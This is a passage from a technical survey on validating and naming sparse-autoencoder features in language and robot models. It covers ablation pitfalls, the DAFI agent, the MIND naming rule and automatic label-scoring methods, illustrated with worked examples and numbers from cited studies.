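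When ablating a feature has no effect, the result applies only to the output that the researcher measured. The neutrino model estimates the direction of particles from flashes of light in Antarctic ice, and some of its features track the brightness and quality of the signal. Removing or overwriting these features left the predicted direction almost unchanged, whereas replacing all of the model's activity with its average moved it by 56 degrees. The researchers then trained a second output module on the same activity to predict the error in the predicted direction. This module did depend on features for bright, clean signals, so calling them unused would have been accurate only for the direction output.

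Even full agreement among the different kinds of evidence doesn't establish the mechanism. Lamsiyah and colleagues show this with a small example adapted from earlier work. A network's activity has three entries, and its output is the sum of the second and third. Input A gives (2, 0, 1) and input B gives (0, 0, 0), so the outputs are 1 and 0. The second entry is zero for both inputs and the network ignores the first, so the difference in output comes entirely from the third. Suppose a researcher tests the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. A's component along it is (1, 1, 0), and copying this into B raises B's output to 1. Removing it from A leaves (1, −1, 1), with an output of 0, so ablation also seems to confirm that the direction matters. But both edits changed the output through the second entry and left the third unchanged. The researcher can find the mistake by testing the first two entries separately,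 because changing the first has no effect and the second is the same for both inputs.

### DAFI and its three hypotheses

A difference between a feature's input and output may be the most common of these patterns. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, September 2026) introduced DAFI (Dual-End Agentic Feature Interpretation), an agent that looks for a connection between the two. It uses a language model to form separate hypotheses about what activates a feature and what the feature promotes when amplified, then a third about how these are related. In the paper's example, a feature fires on "cat" and "kitten" and promotes "cute" and "lovely". It turns a mention of cats into affectionate language, so the label "cats" or "affection" alone would describe only half of what it does.

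| Hypothesis | Score | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Harmonic mean of two shares: texts fitting the hypothesis that activate the feature, and near misses that don't | 0.8 for each share |
| Output | Share of the total rise in token scores that the hypothesis covers, minus a penalty for covering tokens that fall | 0.5 |
| Functional | A language model's rating, from 1 to 5, of how well the evidence supports the connection | 4 |

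The penalty discourages vague output hypotheses. In an invented example, amplifying the cat feature raises the scores of "cute" by 3, "lovely" by 2 and "table" by 1, and lowers the score of "fierce" by 1.5. The hypothesis "affectionate words" covers 5 of the 6 points of increase, so it scores 0.83. "Words describing animals" also covers "fierce", which reduces its score to 0.58.

DAFI can revise failed hypotheses for up to ten rounds, collecting new evidence as it goes. For one feature, the 45 available firing examples were mostly the English word "the". DAFI then tested each token in the vocabulary individually and found that the feature also fires on Italian forms such as "nella" and "nei" ("in the"), which led to a much more specific input hypothesis.

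Of 250 features in Gemma-2-2B, 8 per cent passed all three tests before revision and 80 per cent passed after it. Some of this increase may come from fitting the hypotheses to the tests, since the agent sees its scores and keeps its best round. Scoring the final hypotheses on new texts would give a fairer figure. The result also depends on the pass marks, and only 16.4 per cent would pass if the functional hypothesis had to score 5.

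Liu and colleagues compared DAFI with SAGE, Token Change and Claude Code. SAGE is an agent that describes only what activates a feature. Token Change, from Gur-Arieh and colleagues, describes the tokens that become more likely when a feature is amplified. Claude Code is a general coding agent.

| Method | Features | Input score | Output score | Language-model tokens per feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
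| SAGE | 100 | 78.3% | – | 796,000 |
| Token Change | 100 | – | 27.8% | 4,840 |
| Claude Code, no budget limit | 25 | 94.0% | 54.8% | 13.3 million |
| DAFI | 100 | 91.4% | 66.7% | 758,000 |

DAFI's improvement over SAGE is fairly convincing because the two methods use similar numbers of tokens. The comparison with Token Change is less fair, since DAFI uses about 157 times as many tokens and revises its hypotheses using the score reported in the table.

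Two of the researchers also rated 40 features by hand without seeing DAFI's scores or each other's ratings. On whether the functional hypothesis was plausible, one researcher's decisions matched DAFI's for 95.0 per cent of features and the other's for 92.5 per cent. A second language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, matched the original judge on 87.1 per cent of output decisions and 80.4 per cent of functional ones.

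For 215 of the 250 features, both the input and the output hypothesis passed. A language model, with review by the researchers, sorted these into three classes:

- Equivalent: the input and output express the same core concept. One such feature fires on construction materials and promotes "mortar" and "limestone".
- Shift: the concepts differ, but the evidence supports a connection. One feature fires on tourism and promotes destinations such as "Malibu" and "Puglia".
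- Break: the evidence supports both descriptions but no connection between them. One feature fires on "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry".

Shift accounted for 63.7 per cent and Break for 7.0 per cent, so the input and output differed in meaning for 70.7 per cent of these features. This share depends on how strictly one defines "the same concept". A feature that fires on legal citations and promotes "statutes" and "enacted" counts as a Shift, but someone else might call it Equivalent. The two human raters gave the same class to only 70 per cent of their 40 features. The border between Shift and Break is also uncertain, because a language model can find a connection between almost any two ideas. Pairing each input with the output of a randomly chosen feature would show how often the judge reports a connection that isn't there.

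Still, the main result fits with what Arad and colleagues found, which is that features rarely have both high input scores and high output scores. Their finding relied on matching tokens instead of a judge's opinion. An interpretation based only on firing examples should therefore not include claims about the output.

### The five-stage method

*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) puts the tests in a fixed order. A researcher states the hypotheses in advance, extracts candidate features, tests them with interventions, checks whether the results survive changes to the prompts, and measures how well the features work in practice. Munigety tried this in May 2026 on GPT-2 small, using prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object.

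Munigety trained an autoencoder with 1,024 features on the activity at the last word of 2,000 such prompts. For each of the 16 names, at least one feature had an average activation of 30 to 52 when that person was the recipient and 0 to 7 when they were the giver. Correlation alone would justify labelling these features "Mary is the indirect object" and so on.

The causal stage weakened these labels considerably. Munigety measured the gap between the two names' logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. Ablating a feature reduced this gap by an average of 0.67 on prompts where its name was the answer, and had almost no effect on others. Since the gap started at about 3.8, the odds in favour of the correct name fell from roughly 43:1 to 22:1. When Munigety ablated 15 of the features together, the model was still correct on 98.4 per cent of prompts, so the features contribute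 to the answer but aren't necessary for it.

Munigety attributes this to redundancy, meaning that the model has other ways to find the answer. That is plausible, but the experiment with 15 features is weak evidence for it. The ten most selective features belong to ten different names, so on any one prompt most of the ablated features were unrelated to the answer. A better test would ablate all the features for the same name.

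More selective features tended to have smaller effects. The feature for Sid was 321 times as active when Sid was the recipient as when he was the giver, and ablating it reduced the gap by 0.34. The feature for Jane was only 19 times as active, but ablating it reduced the gap by 1.16. Across ten features, the correlation between selectivity and effect was −0.56. With so few features, a correlation of this size could easily be due to chance (p is about 0.09), but there is no sign that more selective features have larger effects.

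When the prompts were reworded to "it was John who handed a drink to", all ten features still fired strongly, but the average effect of ablation fell from 0.89 to 0.42, and the effect for Sid almost disappeared. An interpretation can therefore make one claim about what activates these features in both wordings, but it needs to report their effect separately for each.

The five stages do not rule out one rival interpretation. In every prompt, the recipient's name is also the correct next word, so "Mary is the indirect object" and "the next word is Mary" fit the data equally well. A sentence such as "John gave Mary a" would distinguish them, because Mary is still the recipient but not the next word.

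Munigety suggests that such partial effects are typical of language models, and that features with large effects or none are less common. One small model and one task can't establish that, but they show why an evidence record needs to include the size of an effect as well as its direction.

### The mechanistic-validity checklist

Mechanistic Validity sets a stricter standard. Its taxonomy, last updated in May 2026, has about 27 criteria in five groups. For a feature label, they amount to the following.

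| Type of validity | Question | Examples of criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | Is the claim precise enough to be wrong? | A stated result that would refute it; no firing on close alternatives |
| Internal | Does the feature cause the behaviour? | Necessity, sufficiency, specificity |
| External | Is the effect predictable and general? | Graded response to strength, few side effects, different prompts |
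| Measurement | Would a repeat give the same result? | The same feature in another training run; a threshold set in advance |
| Interpretive | Does the label stay within the evidence? | Alternatives excluded, scope stated |

The results place a claim in one of the five tiers described in Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts*:

1. Proposed: the claim is testable and has at least one measurement behind it.
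2. Causally suggestive: ablation changes the behaviour more than a random control of the same size does, and the effect is large enough to matter.
3. Mechanistically supported: the mechanism is also sufficient and specific, and the result repeats.
4. Triangulated: methods with different assumptions agree. Running one method again with new settings doesn't count.
5. Validated (within scope): the account is complete for a stated range of inputs and has made a new quantitative prediction that proved correct.

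A claim must meet every requirement of a tier to reach it. Two other verdicts are outside this order: "Underdetermined" means the evidence fits several accounts about equally well, and "Disconfirmed" means the evidence contradicts the claim. The case study places most sparse features in "Proposed" and the best ones close to "Causally suggestive", mainly because other methods have not found the same features, different training runs often produce different ones, and researchers rarely exclude alternative labels.

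These are fair criticisms, but the checklist was designed for claims that a component carries out a particular computation. A label that makes no such claim can be useful without meeting its standard. If a researcher only wants to find apologies in a million letters, high precision and recall on new letters are enough, but the checklist would keep the feature in the lowest tier until someone ablated it. The checklist is too lenient in one respect, since it accepts random controls for the second tier instead of requiring comparison with other features that have similar activity.

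The verdict format is the most useful part for everyday work. It lists the strongest evidence, the weakest evidence, the scope of the claim and the main gap to fill next. These four lines fit well at the bottom of an evidence record.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A feature fires on 1,600 of 100,000 English sentences, and its strongest firings are all on apologies. But 40 per cent of the firings come from customer-service text, which makes up only 5 per cent of the corpus, so customer service has a lift of 8. The researcher divides the sentences by whether they contain an apology and whether they come from customer-service text.

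| Sentences | Number | Feature fires | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service, apology | 1,000 | 628 | 62.8% |
| Other text, apology | 1,200 | 720 | 60.0% |
| Customer service, no apology | 4,000 | 12 | 0.30% |
| Other text, no apology | 93,800 | 240 | 0.26% |

If the feature fired on customer-service text only because that text contains many apologies, it would fire on about 623 customer-service sentences. It fires on 640, so accounting for apologies reduces the lift from 8 to 1.03. The label "apology" has a precision of 84 per cent and a recall of 61 per cent.

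The researcher then runs three more tests. In the first, they rewrite apologies without words such as "sorry". In the second, they ablate the feature on new prompts that stop partway through an apology, such as "That was my mistake and I am so". In the third, they steer the feature within its natural range while the model answers ordinary requests.

| Evidence | Result | Uncertainty | Excludes | Leaves open |
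|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep | Apologies in all of the strongest 800 firings and 69% of the weakest 800 | Some borderline apologies | A label that fits only a few extreme cases | Customer service; the word "sorry" |
| Concentration | 900 effective documents; the largest supplies 1% | Small | A quirk of one document | A style that many documents share |
| Enrichment | Customer service has a lift of 8 | Small | Chance | Apologies as a confounder |
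| Conditional effect | Lift of 1.03; among apologies, a rate 2.8 points higher in customer service | −1 to +7 points | Customer service as the main trigger | The word "sorry" |
| Paraphrase | Still fires on 81 of 100 rewritten apologies | 72 to 87% | The word "sorry" as the only trigger | Regret in general |
| Ablation | Probability of "sorry" falls from 60 to 42%; at most 2 points for matched controls | Fall of 13 to 23 points | No influence on "sorry" | An effect on politeness in general |
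| Steering | Replies with an apology rise from 8 to 46%; those with "please" or "thank you" go from 20 to 21% | About 7 points either way | Politeness in general | Other languages and greater strengths |

The top four rows come from one corpus, so their agreement counts as one body of evidence. The paraphrases add some new wording, and the two interventions use new prompts.

The researcher can now interpret the feature as one that fires on about three fifths of English apologies, mostly regardless of their wording. Within an apology, it makes "sorry" more likely, and adding its direction produces apologies in other contexts. The researcher leaves customer service out of the interpretation, despite its lift of 8. About 16 per cent of firings are not on apologies, and all of these are in the weaker half, so a higher threshold would reduce false positives.

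The four lines at the bottom of the record would be:

- Strongest evidence: ablation, with matched controls.
- Weakest evidence: reliability, since everything depends on one autoencoder.
- Scope: English text, this layer, and steering within the natural range.
- Main gap: whether a second autoencoder contains the same feature.

On the checklist, this would count as "Causally suggestive".

### The same feature with a different steering result

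Now suppose only the steering row changes. The share of replies with an apology rises only from 8 to 11 per cent, while the share with "please" or "thank you" rises from 20 to 63 per cent, and the text remains fluent.

The input half of the interpretation should still refer to apologies, not to politeness in general. The corpus contains 10,000 polite sentences without an apology, and the feature fires on 40 of them (0.40 per cent), compared with 0.24 per cent of the remaining sentences. "Politeness" would therefore have a recall of only 11 per cent as a description of what activates the feature.

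The output half of the label has to change. The feature fires on apologies and its direction promotes polite language, so its DAFI category changes from Equivalent to Shift. Someone searching for apologies can still use it, but someone who wants the model to apologise more should choose another feature.

The ablation result now fits either an apology effect or a general politeness effect. "Sorry" is itself a polite word, and almost the only one that fits after "I am so", so removing either effect would lower its probability. Repeating the ablation on thank-you letters wouldn't help, because the feature rarely fires there and there would be nothing to remove. A better prompt has an apology followed by a request, such as "Sorry to trouble you again, but could you", with the feature still active at the last word. If ablation makes "please" less likely there, the model relies on the feature for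 more than apologies. If ablation only ever lowers the probability of "sorry", the feature may produce general politeness only when a researcher adds its direction where it would normally be inactive.

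## Choosing a name

A feature's interpretation may take several sentences, but a table or feature browser has room for only a few words. By convention, most researchers name the feature after its dominant pattern, the kind of input that accounts for most of its activity. This is sensible because few features respond to only one thing. But "dominant" can mean at least four things, which can lead to different names.

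### What "dominant" can mean

In an invented example, a feature fires 1,000 times in a corpus, and a reader sorts the firings into four groups. The last column shows how much the model's prediction error rises, on average, when a researcher ablates the feature on each group.

| Pattern (invented) | Firings | Average activation | Total activation | Among the 50 strongest | Effect of ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
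| Rain | 500 | 1 | 500 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Storms at sea | 300 | 3 | 900 | 10 | 0.03 |
| Shipwrecks | 80 | 8 | 640 | 40 | 0.05 |
| Insurance claims | 120 | 2 | 240 | 0 | 0.40 |

Someone who counts firings will call this feature "rain", and someone who adds up activation will call it "storms at sea". The strongest firings, which a browser shows first, suggest "shipwrecks", although only 8 per cent of firings are on shipwrecks. A researcher who cares about what the model relies on would choose "insurance claims". "Bad weather and its damage" covers all four groups, but it also predicts firings on snow and drought, for which the table has no evidence.

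Published naming rules differ in the same way. To name a feature, *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) counts its firings on 500 images and finds the object category that covers the largest share of them. More than nine in ten of the sampled features got no name, so the study could not compare names between autoencoders trained from different random starts. So many features may have gone unnamed partly because the list of names covered only objects, not textures or colours.

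Wang and colleagues, who trained autoencoders on averages over spans of text, instead gave a language model ten typical strong firings of each feature. A concept had to explain at least six of the ten, while a surface rule, such as an exact word or a punctuation mark, had to explain at least eight. If no reusable rule covered six, the feature got no name. These thresholds favour concepts over surface rules. Ten is also a very small sample. If a pattern appears in six of ten randomly chosen firings, it could plausibly appear in anywhere from 31 to 83 per cent of all firings.

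### The MIND rule for robot policies

In November 2026, Ahmed and colleagues published a rule that allows no judgement once the list of possible names is fixed. The rule is part of MIND (Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Diagnosis), their method for explaining why robots fail at tasks. They set all the constants before examining any feature.

1. Fix a list of concepts before looking at any activations. Some describe the current state, such as "bowl grasped", and others the coming action, such as "gripper closing next". The simulator records when each concept is true, and on a real robot automatic labelling does this.
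2. For each feature, try four firing thresholds: zero, and 10, 20 and 30 per cent of the feature's highest activation.
3. Calculate precision and recall for every combination of concept and threshold. Keep a combination if precision is at least 90 per cent, recall is at least 5 per cent and the feature fires at least 50 times.
4. Of the combinations that remain, choose the one with the highest recall. The threshold becomes part of the name.
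5. Test the name on episodes that played no part in choosing it, without changing the threshold. It holds if it meets the same minimums, the firings come from at least five episodes, and no episode supplies more than half of them.

For an invented feature, suppose "gripper closing next" is true on 1,000 frames and "gripper near the bowl" on 4,000.

| Concept (invented) | Threshold | Firings | Precision | Recall | Kept |
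|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper closing next | 0 | 900 | 62% | 56% | No |
| Gripper closing next | 10% | 400 | 92% | 37% | Yes |
| Gripper closing next | 20% | 200 | 97% | 19% | Yes |
| Gripper near the bowl | 0 | 900 | 93% | 21% | Yes |
| Gripper near the bowl | 10% | 400 | 96% | 10% | Yes |
| Gripper near the bowl | 20% | 200 | 98% | 4.9% | No |

The feature is named "gripper closing next", with a threshold of 10 per cent. It would have been named "gripper near the bowl" if zero had been the only threshold used.

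Choosing the concept with the highest recall favours narrow names, but the name can be no narrower than the narrowest concept on the list. At the 10 per cent threshold, both concepts are true on nearly all of the feature's firings, so the rarer one has the higher recall.

The 90 per cent minimum makes MIND much stricter than the dominant-pattern convention. The storm feature would get none of its four names, because even among its 50 strongest firings only 80 per cent are on shipwrecks. The minimum for recall is lenient by comparison, since a name can hold even if the feature does not fire in 95 per cent of the cases where the concept is true.

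Ahmed and colleagues tested the rule on three robot policies. As controls, they applied it to single entries of the model's activity (raw coordinates) and to random directions.

| Policy | Names that held on new episodes | Raw coordinates | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, each of three autoencoders | 15–31 features for coming actions, 13–28 for states | 0 | 0 |
| LingBot-VLA, lifting a pot | 37–39 of 74 concepts | 22–29 | 14 |
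| LingBot-VLA, pressing a bell | 16–23 of 74 concepts | 12–14 | 12 |
| π0.5 in simulation, each of four tasks | 42–53 concepts | 13–16 | 8–11 |
| π0.5 on a real robot, stove task | 28 features for 14 concepts | 0 | 0 |
| π0.5 on a real robot, stacking cups | 12 features for 6 concepts | 0 | 0 |

The controls are essential because high precision and recall alone can be weak evidence. On the real robot, some concepts, such as the hand being open, are true at every action token at once. On the stove task, 3,231 random directions passed the rule for such concepts, compared with 61 features. Ahmed and colleagues therefore counted these concepts separately, and the table leaves them out.

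The names are also less stable than the features. Two OpenVLA autoencoders trained from different random starts shared 81 to 83 per cent of their named features, but only 73 per cent of the shared ones had the same name in both. The ranking of two concepts with similar recall could easily change between training runs, so publishing the second-ranked concept along with the chosen one would be useful.

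### What happened when the researchers clamped named features

To test whether OpenVLA uses features named in this way to act, Ahmed and colleagues clamped individual features to 1.5 times their highest activation while the model controlled a simulated arm. For twelve of fourteen motion concepts, the share of steps in which the arm moved in the named direction rose from 0.00–0.25 to 0.92–1.00. Clamping other features or adding random directions to the activations raised the share by at most 0.08 for these twelve concepts.

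Both exceptions were for downward movement, where the share rose from 0.34 to 0.68 in one set of tasks and from 0.35 to 0.54 in another. Adding the directions of all the features with that name raised the share to 1.00 in both sets, which suggests that several features contribute to downward movement.

These effects are large, but they come from the best candidate feature for each movement. Among the features whose names had held, the team clamped the one with the highest recall. If no name for a movement had held, they used the feature that matched it best, provided its precision was above 50 per cent. The experiment therefore doesn't show that every named feature drives the movement in its name.

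In π0.5, clamping a named feature had the opposite effect to the one its name suggested. The feature fires when the arm is about to move in the direction +x, and its name held on new episodes. Clamping it reduced the share of steps along +x from 0.36 to 0.06, whereas clamping random features gave 0.48. Clamping another feature, which matched movement along −x too poorly to be named, raised the share along +x to 1.00, and the robot then failed every attempt at its task. Directions trained with labels to predict the movement also steered the arm the wrong way, so the autoencoder was not the cause.

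Ahmed and colleagues say the inversion is not an error in the name. They are right if "+x" describes when the feature fires, but an engineer who used the name to choose a feature for steering would move the arm in the wrong direction.

### Tokens, phrases and categories

MIND needs a list of concepts and a record of when each is true, and language researchers rarely have these. The simplest alternative is to label each feature with the tokens that activate it most, without writing a description. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory*, did this for the 131,072 features of an autoencoder for the language model GPT-OSS-20B. They ran about 83.5 million tokens of mathematical text through the model, recorded each feature's highest activation on each distinct token, and labelled the feature with the top five tokens.

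Using a list of tokens as the label takes no judgement, and the same data always give the same label. This method labelled 99.0 per cent of the features, but only because it labels every feature that fires, whether or not the tokens have anything in common. The label "3, 75, 36, 4, 30" plainly suggests numbers, but "sides, ors, have, one, frog" has no apparent theme. A token can also enter the list because of a single exceptional occurrence, and the reader doesn't see the sentence it came from.

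The more common method is to have a language model write a phrase or a sentence. Phrases are easier to read than token lists, but a fluent phrase can make a poor fit harder to notice. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) examines a feature that fires on "growing" in "growing grim about the mouth". Its automatic label refers to physical actions or exertion, which hardly fits the quotation. The examples that activate the feature most strongly suggest that it fires on verbs that take a part of the body as an argument.

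A name can also change as evidence comes in. Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability*, studied a model trained to write novels. They had a language model propose labels for patterns in 3,600 generated texts, and merged these labels into a list of 1,632. They used the list to search for features, then had a language model rename each feature from the passages that activate it. They kept the original label as a record of how they had found the feature. This record is useful because someone who finds a feature by searching for mysteries has mostly seen it in mysteries. But the model that chose the new names also saw the old ones, so the new names are not an independent check.

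Zierstek and colleagues then tested whether each feature favours a word that fits its name over one that doesn't. A feature for investigation scenes favoured "secret" over "ordinary" by 0.46 on the logit scale, but "romance" over "conspiracy" by 0.74, so they gave it the softer name "secret/uncanny investigation". A broader group of features had an average effect of only 0.016, so they called it a "generic archetype paragraph mode" rather than "strategy" or "survival". Weakening a name makes sense when the evidence is mixed, but the investigation feature supported the expected word in only 44 per cent of cases. Even the softer name is therefore doubtful as a description of the feature's effect, though it may fairly describe when the feature fires.

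When researchers only need to compare groups of features, they can sort the features into categories. Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, used 17 categories, including "temporal markers" and "negative behaviors". In their guidelines, they told annotators to read tokens in context, use "Uncategorized" if no single interpretation had good support, and choose the dominant category if several applied, but they did not define "dominant".

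Two experts worked independently and agreed on 84.2 per cent of features, and a third settled the rest. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.79:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The two experts' raw agreement of 84.2 per cent and kappa of 0.79 imply a chance agreement of about 25 per cent, since (0.842 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25) ≈ 0.79. That kappa is high, but both experts had seen the category GPT-4o suggested for each feature. If both tended to follow the suggestion, they would agree even where it was wrong.

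### The Italy feature

A clear, specific name can still be wrong. GPT-4o had described feature 50817 of Gemma-2-9B as "names of researchers and scientific authors". In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) looked for the single feature that best solved each of 113 classification tasks, and this one was the best at recognising items connected with Italy. Given one item connected with Italy and one that is not, a classifier based on this feature alone ranks the Italian one higher 98.9 per cent of the time.

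The mistake could have arisen if the strongest examples were Italian surnames in lists of citations. The description would then fit every example but omit what they had in common. One could easily check this by comparing the feature's activations on the names of Italian researchers and researchers from elsewhere, and then adding Italian towns. Kantamneni and colleagues conclude that the feature fires on Italian concepts. This is plausible, but a feature for Italian-looking names might also do well on the task. If the feature fired on the surnames and towns but not on "pasta", "Italian names" would be a better label than "Italy".

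Naming every feature after the task it solves would be just as wrong, because success on a task can show that a description has missed something without showing what the right name is. In the same study, feature 105150 distinguished text written by ChatGPT from human text 82 per cent of the time, although it fires mainly on full stops and other punctuation. In that dataset, the AI texts were more likely to end in a full stop and the human texts in a space, so "AI-generated text" would have been a worse name than "punctuation".

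### Wording the name

A name should make clear whether it describes what triggers the feature or what the feature does to the output. One convention is to begin effect names with "say". Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* describes a labelling method that uses the tokens a feature promotes and is better at identifying such features. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (Birardi, 2025) uses fixed rules to sort features into "Semantic", "Relationship" and "Say-X" groups. The rules are based on how activations vary across prompts, so a "Say-X" name is still a prediction about the effect. For the π0.5 feature, "fires before +x, pushes towards −x" would be clumsy but safe.

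The forum post *how a failed experiment broke and fixed my view on feature* proposes sorting features into "input", "output", "cross" and "obscure" before anyone labels them. The proposal is untested, but it would at least make the labeller decide what kind of name is needed.

The name should also be the narrowest one that covers the evidence. Kantamneni and colleagues studied a feature described as "mentions of living rooms". A classifier based on it scored 0.99 on English sentences, where 0.5 is chance, but only 0.64 on French ones. When the team translated "living room" into 15 languages, the feature was more active on the English phrase than on any translation and did not activate on the French one, so "the English phrase 'living room'" is a better name. But "the English word 'coffee'" would be too narrow for the layer-18 coffee feature that Ronge and colleagues tested, which fires in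 English, German and Japanese.

Mental terms such as "reasoning", "deception" or "intention" need particular care because they usually imply far more than the tests measured. Ma and colleagues found that, depending on the model, layer and data, 30 to 78 per cent of their candidate reasoning features drew more than half of their activation from 30 tokens. "Reasoning vocabulary" is a safer name for such a feature unless it also fires when that vocabulary is absent.

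A category's name can easily omit the caution in its definition. Mai and colleagues define one category as features that track the language of causal reasoning and cues about the order of events, but they call it "Causal Reasoning". Someone who sees only a chart of the results is likely to think the features track the reasoning itself. Ustaomeroglu and Qu use the term "mental state", but they first define it as the broad phase of a computation, such as setting up a problem or checking a result. This definition makes the claim testable, though others may repeat the term without it.

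Every name should come with the feature's number, layer and autoencoder. *Beyond the Black Box* (Tatsat and Shater, 2026) lists features that help predict whether an AI agent needs a tool. Three are labelled "mathematical expressions, numbers", "numbers and numerical data" and "numerical values, sequences", and readers need the feature numbers to tell them apart. Another feature is labelled "legal and formal language" in one table and "legal / formal policy language" in the next, and only its number, 106,054, shows that it is the same feature. The layer is needed too, because two of the paper's Gemma features have the number 10,969, one in layer 40 and one in layer 53.

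The record should also mention any secondary patterns. Nagilla and colleagues associate feature 4205 with procedural and evaluative language, such as "remember" and "must", but they call this interpretation suggestive because the feature also fires on common function words. Anyone using the feature to find evaluative language would need to know this, since function words are so common that they could account for many of the firings.

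### The case for short, bold names

A diagram of how a model produces one answer can contain dozens of features, and no one can take in dozens of carefully hedged sentences at once. According to Birardi, an experienced analyst can take about two hours to interpret the diagram for a single prompt. A bold name is also easier to refute. A feature named "apologies" should activate on the next apology, whereas almost any result would fit "language associated with various social situations". Some researchers therefore prefer to publish a short, confident name and correct it later.

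Tatsat and Shater argue for readable labels on practical grounds. They want the person reviewing a monitor's warning that an agent is about to take a risky action to see named features as well as a score. They accept lower accuracy in exchange for these labels. Their classifier predicted whether GPT-OSS 20B needed a tool with 75.3 per cent accuracy using autoencoder features and 81.8 per cent using the model's full activity. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 71.4 and 81.0 per cent.

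One paper, whose monitor uses sparse features to rate the risk of actions, describes its feature labels as "brief interpretability anchors", not definitive names. But if readable labels are the reason for giving up 6 to 10 percentage points of accuracy, the labels have to be good. The label "Usernames, passwords, authentication" could help a reviewer understand why the monitor rated an action as risky, but "Motivation / overcoming challenges", the label of another feature used for rating risk, could not.

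There are good reasons to keep names short, but they don't justify broad names. Narrow names are often shorter as well as more accurate. "The token 'coff'" is shorter than "references to coffee", and "the word 'shall'" is about as short as "legal text". Narrow names are also easier to refute, because they specify exactly which inputs should activate the feature. Correcting a name after publication works only if the correction reaches everyone who has used it, and people seldom update labels they have copied into a table or monitoring system.

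A short name can also link to a fuller record. Ustaomeroglu and Qu did something similar for groups of model states, giving each a name such as "symbolic_transformation" and a one-sentence description. For the invented storm feature, the record might be:

- Name: storms at sea
- Identity: layer 12, feature 4,071, with the model and autoencoder
- Kind of name: trigger, chosen by total activation at a threshold of zero
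- Secondary patterns: rain (half of all firings, mostly weak), shipwrecks (most of the strongest firings), insurance claims (largest effect of ablation)
- Earlier name: "shipwrecks", from the strongest firings

Even with this record, "storms at sea" covers only 30 per cent of the firings. It would be reasonable to raise the threshold until one pattern clearly dominates, or to leave the feature unnamed.

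## Checking the label on new data

"Storms at sea" came from one reader's sorting of 1,000 firings, and nobody has tested it on any others yet. A label can fit every example that suggested it and still be wrong, because the labeller was looking for something those examples had in common. For example, a labeller might read ten firing passages and consider 2,000 descriptions unrelated to the feature, each true of half of all passages. Each description has a 1 in 1,024 chance of fitting all ten passages, so about two of them will. Rereading those ten passages would not show that such a description is wrong, but it should fit only about five of the next ten firing passages.

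The new passages should be held-out data, like the robot episodes on which Ahmed and colleagues tested their names. But a random sample of new text may not test the label. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes a hypothetical feature that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, about 0.01 per cent of tokens. Ten random passages of 32 tokens each have a 97 per cent chance of containing no firing. The label "Socrates" would then look perfect despite omitting Los Angeles, because it correctly predicts that the feature does not fire on any of the ten. A useful test therefore needs deliberately collected passages on which the feature fires, along with passages on which it does not.

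### The automatic scores

Testing thousands of labels by hand would take too long, so researchers usually use two language models. One, the explainer, reads examples where a feature fires and writes the label. The other, the scorer, uses the label to make predictions about texts without seeing the activations. Intruder detection needs only a scorer, because it tests whether a feature's examples have a recognisable pattern before anyone names that pattern.

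| Score | What the scorer receives | What it has to do | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Label and texts | Predict the activation on every token | 0 |
| Detection | Label and texts | Pick out the texts that activate the feature | 0.5 |
| Fuzzing | Label and texts with some tokens marked | Decide whether the marked tokens fit the label | 0.5 |
| Purity | Label and texts | Rate how clearly each text expresses the label | Roughly the share of texts that express it |
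| Intruder detection | Five passages, no label | Find the one that doesn't belong | 0.2 |

The simulation score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. Suppose a feature's activations on five tokens are 0, 0, 4, 0 and 1, and the scorer predicts 0, 0, 8, 2 and 0. The correlation is 0.92. The scale of the predictions doesn't affect the score, since doubling every prediction leaves the correlation unchanged.

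For detection, suppose the scorer accepts eight of ten texts on which the feature fires and rejects nine of ten on which it doesn't. The balanced accuracy is the average of these two shares, 0.85. A scorer that accepted every text would get 0.5. Some studies report the AUC, the probability of ranking a random firing text above a random non-firing one. For yes-or-no answers, the AUC equals the balanced accuracy.

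Fuzzing tests whether the label identifies the right tokens. If a feature labelled "coffee" really fires on "cup of", the label could still score well on detection, because many of the texts the feature fires on mention coffee. It should score worse on fuzzing, where the marked tokens would be "cup of".

To measure purity, the scorer rates each text 0, 1 or 2. The researcher discards the 1s, which are uncertain, and sorts the remaining texts by activation. For each text that expresses the label, the researcher calculates the share of texts up to and including that one that express it. The purity score is the average of these shares. If the first, second and fourth of four texts express the label, the score is (1 + 1 + 3/4)/3 ≈ 0.92.

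In intruder detection, a rater sees four passages that activate the feature and one that does not, and tries to identify the odd one out. Paulo and Belrose (2025) reported an average human accuracy of 65 per cent on 56 features in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*. Accuracy was lower on weakly activating passages but still well above chance, and it stayed above 75 per cent for the most interpretable features. The features mostly appeared less interpretable when a language model did the task than when the human did.

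### How well the scores repeat

In July, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested whether a feature keeps its score when someone repeats the procedure with a small change. They studied two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, with a target of about 250 features per experiment and the same scorer throughout. They changed one thing at a time:

- The corpus was one of two collections of general text, Wikipedia, or computer code.
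- The draw was one of five random selections of ten texts from the feature's 100 most strongly activating ones, with a new explanation each time.
- The explainer was Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini.
- The wording was the original explanation or one of three paraphrases.

They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC):

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

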